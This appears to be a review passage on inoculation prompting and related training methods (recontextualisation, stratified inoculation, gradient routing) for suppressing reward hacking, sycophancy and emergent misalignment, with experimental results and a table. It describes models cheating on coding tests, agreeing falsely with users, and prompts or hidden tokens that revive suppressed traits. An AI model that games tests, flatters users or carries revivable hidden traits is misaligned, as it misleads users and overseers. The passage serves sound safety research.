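### Instructions added at deployment

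An instruction in the system prompt, like the one telling Codex not to mention goblins, is the easiest remedy and takes effect immediately. It doesn't change the model's weights, so the behaviour can return whenever the instruction is missing or the model fails to follow it.

An instruction added after training may also work poorly even while it is in the prompt. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this in SFT experiments, in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* but separate from Tan and colleagues'. In one experiment, they trained a small model on mathematics conversations in which the user was always right, and it learned to agree with users who were wrong. They then tried seven instructions warning that the user might be mistaken, and even the best reduced the false agreement only slightly. In three of their four settings, changing the training prompts worked better than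 adding an instruction afterwards for all or most of the prompts they compared.

### Inoculation prompting step by step

Inoculation prompting asks for the unwanted trait during training so that the model is less likely to show it afterwards. For programs that cheat on tests, it works like this:

1. The developer finds the unwanted trait in the training answers, such as code that only handles the test case in the question.
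2. Each training prompt gets an extra instruction that asks for it, such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case".
3. The model trains on the same answers as before.
4. The developer removes the instruction when the model goes into use.

SFT changes a model most where the example contains something the model was unlikely to produce. If a model shows a yes-or-no habit with probability p, an example of it pushes the habit's log-odds up with a strength of 1 − p. That strength is 0.99 if the model would cheat 1% of the time, but only 0.1 if the added instruction already makes it cheat 90% of the time. The instruction doesn't make other features of the example, such as correct Python syntax, any more likely, so the model still learns them.

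Tan and colleagues found that training with one general prompt, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, which contained insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes in art. The models still learned the narrow behaviour and showed it without the prompt. In the Spanish-and-capitals experiment, GPT-4.1 trained with a prompt asking for Spanish answered in English when the prompt was removed.

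A prompt describing subtle errors in the code prevented most of the misalignment, but a very similar prompt that didn't mention them did not. In another test, Tan and colleagues first taught a model that "Alice" writes in capitals. Prompts that relied on such invented associations worked as inoculations only after the model had learned them.

Wichers and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B only on cheating solutions to programming problems. With two of four inoculation prompts, the model wrote correct programs more often after training than before. They suggest that it learned the syntax and how to follow instructions without adopting the cheating. Prompts that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training tended to suppress it better afterwards, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, no prompt drew out any cheating before training, so prompts could not be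 chosen this way.

Small changes in wording can greatly weaken the effect. Telling the model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct reduced false agreement, but "respond as if" worked far less well. Kaczér and colleagues found a modest effect in their 7-billion-parameter model, with the average rate of misaligned answers falling from 18.8% to 11.5%. The effect was larger in a 32-billion-parameter model.

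### Inoculation during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning the model writes its own training replies, so an inoculation prompt also changes the replies it is trained on. If the prompt leads all eight rollouts in a GRPO group to cheat and pass, every advantage is zero and the group doesn't reinforce cheating. If some rollouts are honest and fail, training still reinforces cheating, but under a prompt that allows it.

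MacDiarmid and colleagues used this method in the experiments where Anthropic's models learned to cheat on coding tasks. They aimed to stop the cheating from leading to wider misconduct, not to stop the cheating itself. Dubiński and colleagues report that the method reduced the resulting misalignment by 75% to 90%. Penalising cheating with an accurate monitor also limited the misalignment.

Safety training after the cheating was less reliable. Its prompts resembled ordinary chat, and it removed the misalignment on tests of that kind, but up to 70% of the original misalignment remained on tests where the model acted as an agent. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since used inoculation in some higher-risk training of Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

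On Qwen3-4B, inoculation was less effective than the best penalties. After the experimenters removed the prompt, the model seldom cheated in some runs, but in others it cheated almost as much as it did without inoculation. The prompt that best protected against cheating also reduced programming ability most. This doesn't contradict MacDiarmid and colleagues' result, because the Qwen experiment measured whether the model kept cheating, while theirs measured misconduct elsewhere.

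### Recontextualisation

Recontextualisation, which Azarbal and colleagues proposed, uses one prompt to generate a reply and another to train on it. Let x⁻ be a prompt that discourages cheating and x⁺ the same task with a prompt that permits it. The model draws a reply y from π(y|x⁻), and the update then follows

A(x, y) · ∇ log π(y|x⁺)

Suppose the model cheats in 50% of replies under the permissive prompt and 5% under the discouraging one. Inoculation would train it on the first set of replies, half of which contain cheating. Recontextualisation would train it on the second set, 95% of which are honest, but under the permissive prompt, so it would learn to answer honestly even where cheating is allowed. It would also learn to associate any remaining cheating with permission to cheat. The drawback is that the replies are generated under one prompt and trained on under the other, so the update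 isn't the exact policy gradient for either.

Swapping prompts after the episodes are finished isn't enough by itself to prevent misalignment. MacDiarmid and colleagues took finished episodes, rewrote the prompts to say that cheating was acceptable, and used the results for supervised fine-tuning. The resulting model was still misaligned, especially when it acted as an agent. Recontextualisation differs because it discourages cheating while the model is writing its responses.

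### Is inoculation partly conditionalisation?

Two of Tan's co-authors later argued that some of inoculation's apparent benefit comes from conditionalisation, in which the model ties what it learns to a fixed sentence in its training prompts. If so, an irrelevant sentence might weaken the unwanted trait just as much, and wanted traits would weaken too.

To test this, they replaced the single inoculation prompt with thousands of rephrasings. In one experiment, the training answers were in French and in capitals, and they wanted the model to learn only the French. After training with one fixed prompt asking for capitals, the model used almost no capitals but also hardly any French. After training with the rephrasings instead, it used French and still avoided capitals.

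That was the best result for inoculation. In most of the other setups, rephrasing brought back the unwanted trait as well. With insecure code, it eliminated the reduction in emergent misalignment, and with bad medical advice, it left only a slight reduction. Some inoculation prompts also asked for exactly what the training answers showed, which left the model little to learn of any kind. This can look like selective protection.

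The original controls partly answer the objection. Tan and colleagues' near-identical prompt failed to inoculate, and Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions worked much worse than relevant ones, usually over at least five runs. The mere presence of a fixed sentence can't explain those results. The rephrasing experiments had only one run per condition, and rephrasing may weaken real inoculation as well as conditionalisation. The critics think most of the effect is real when inoculation works well, but they couldn't say how much.

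Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), who include Tan and one of the critics, responded to the criticism with a modified method in *Don't Inoculate Everything*. They took the 5% of examples that showed only the wanted trait and repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training. These examples had varied prompts that didn't ask for the unwanted trait, while all the others had the inoculation prompt. The model could therefore learn directly to show the wanted trait everywhere.

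Across six combinations of model and traits, this stratified version on average kept more of the wanted trait than ordinary inoculation and leaked less of the unwanted one. It also outperformed repeating the same clean examples under the inoculation prompt, so extra clean data doesn't explain the whole gain. The method is vulnerable to sorting errors that treat mixed examples as clean, which increased the leakage considerably. Inoculating clean examples by mistake did little harm. All these experiments used SFT.

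### Prompts that bring the trait back

If a model learns to associate a trait with the inoculation prompt, that prompt can bring the trait back. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, using the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, most of the resulting models almost never gave their name as Hitler, while models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. With the inoculation prompt restored, the inoculated models gave that name nearly 100% of the time. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often had this effect, although far fewer prompts did when the models were trained with a different inoculation prompt.

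Training a model on its own replies, as reinforcement learning does, may reduce the misalignment that appears when the inoculation prompt is restored. With the prompt restored, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on false trivia answers it had written itself, and 21.6% of the time after training on false answers written by another model. Qwen3-32B showed no such reduction.

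Including written reasoning in the training answers may also help. When the experimenters did this for DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate fell from 18.4% to 3.1%. But it still fell to 6.3% when they deleted the reasoning and kept only the answers and the empty tags, so the reasoning text accounts for only a small part of the drop. Dubiński and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues tested their models without the inoculation prompt, so the 75% to 90% reduction doesn't show what would happen if someone restored it.

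Blocking the exact wording of the inoculation prompt is unlikely to be enough to stop a trait from returning. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, found that similar wording only partly predicts which prompts revive a trait. A prompt is more likely to revive it if it puts the model into an internal state similar to the one the inoculation prompt produces. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented "quarantine" token, and a measure of misalignment rose from 0.21 to 0.38 under a sandbox cue and to 0.51 under a quarantine cue.

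Africa and Holmes tried to make the trigger unavailable to users. They taught a frozen model a new token that stands for the unwanted trait, used that token as the entire inoculation prompt during SFT, and deleted it before deployment. In a Qwen model trained on reckless sports advice, typing the English inoculation prompt produced misaligned answers 32% of the time after stratified inoculation and 0.1% after the new method. The method failed on sycophancy and harassment. An automated search with access to the weights also found prompts that revived some of the trait in two of three models, so the method can hide a trait without removing it.

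### Good habits confined along with bad ones

A method that removes the trait more thoroughly can also remove wanted behaviour. Africa and Holmes compared their method with gradient routing, which sends the updates from flagged examples into separate parameters, then deletes those parameters. The next table shows results for two models after SFT on programs that cheat by hard-coding the expected answer.

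| Model and method | Cheats without being asked | Cheats when asked | Writes correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, stratified inoculation | 5.3% | 80.1% | 67.0% |
| Gemma, deleted token | 5.4% | 73.7% | 62.8% |
| Gemma, gradient routing | 2.3% | 2.4% | 32.3% |
| OLMo, stratified inoculation | 5.7% | 80.9% | 60.3% |
| OLMo, deleted token | 5.6% | 10.4% | 55.6% |
| OLMo, gradient routing | 4.7% | 5.0% | 49.9% |

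For both models, the method with the least cheating also had the fewest correct programs. On Gemma, gradient routing almost eliminated cheating but halved the share of correct programs. Untrained Gemma already cheated 96.9% of the time when asked to, so much of its cheating in the third column comes from following instructions, not from the training.

A system prompt distinctive enough to confine jokes can also confine any caution rewarded under it, but a developer who rewards warnings about medicines probably wants similar care with firmware updates. Stratified inoculation suggests treating the two habits differently. The developer would reward caution under many system prompts and on many tasks, but reward jokes only under the playful prompt and penalise them elsewhere. To do this, the developer has to decide before training which habits should spread, and needs a reward that can distinguish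 them from the others.
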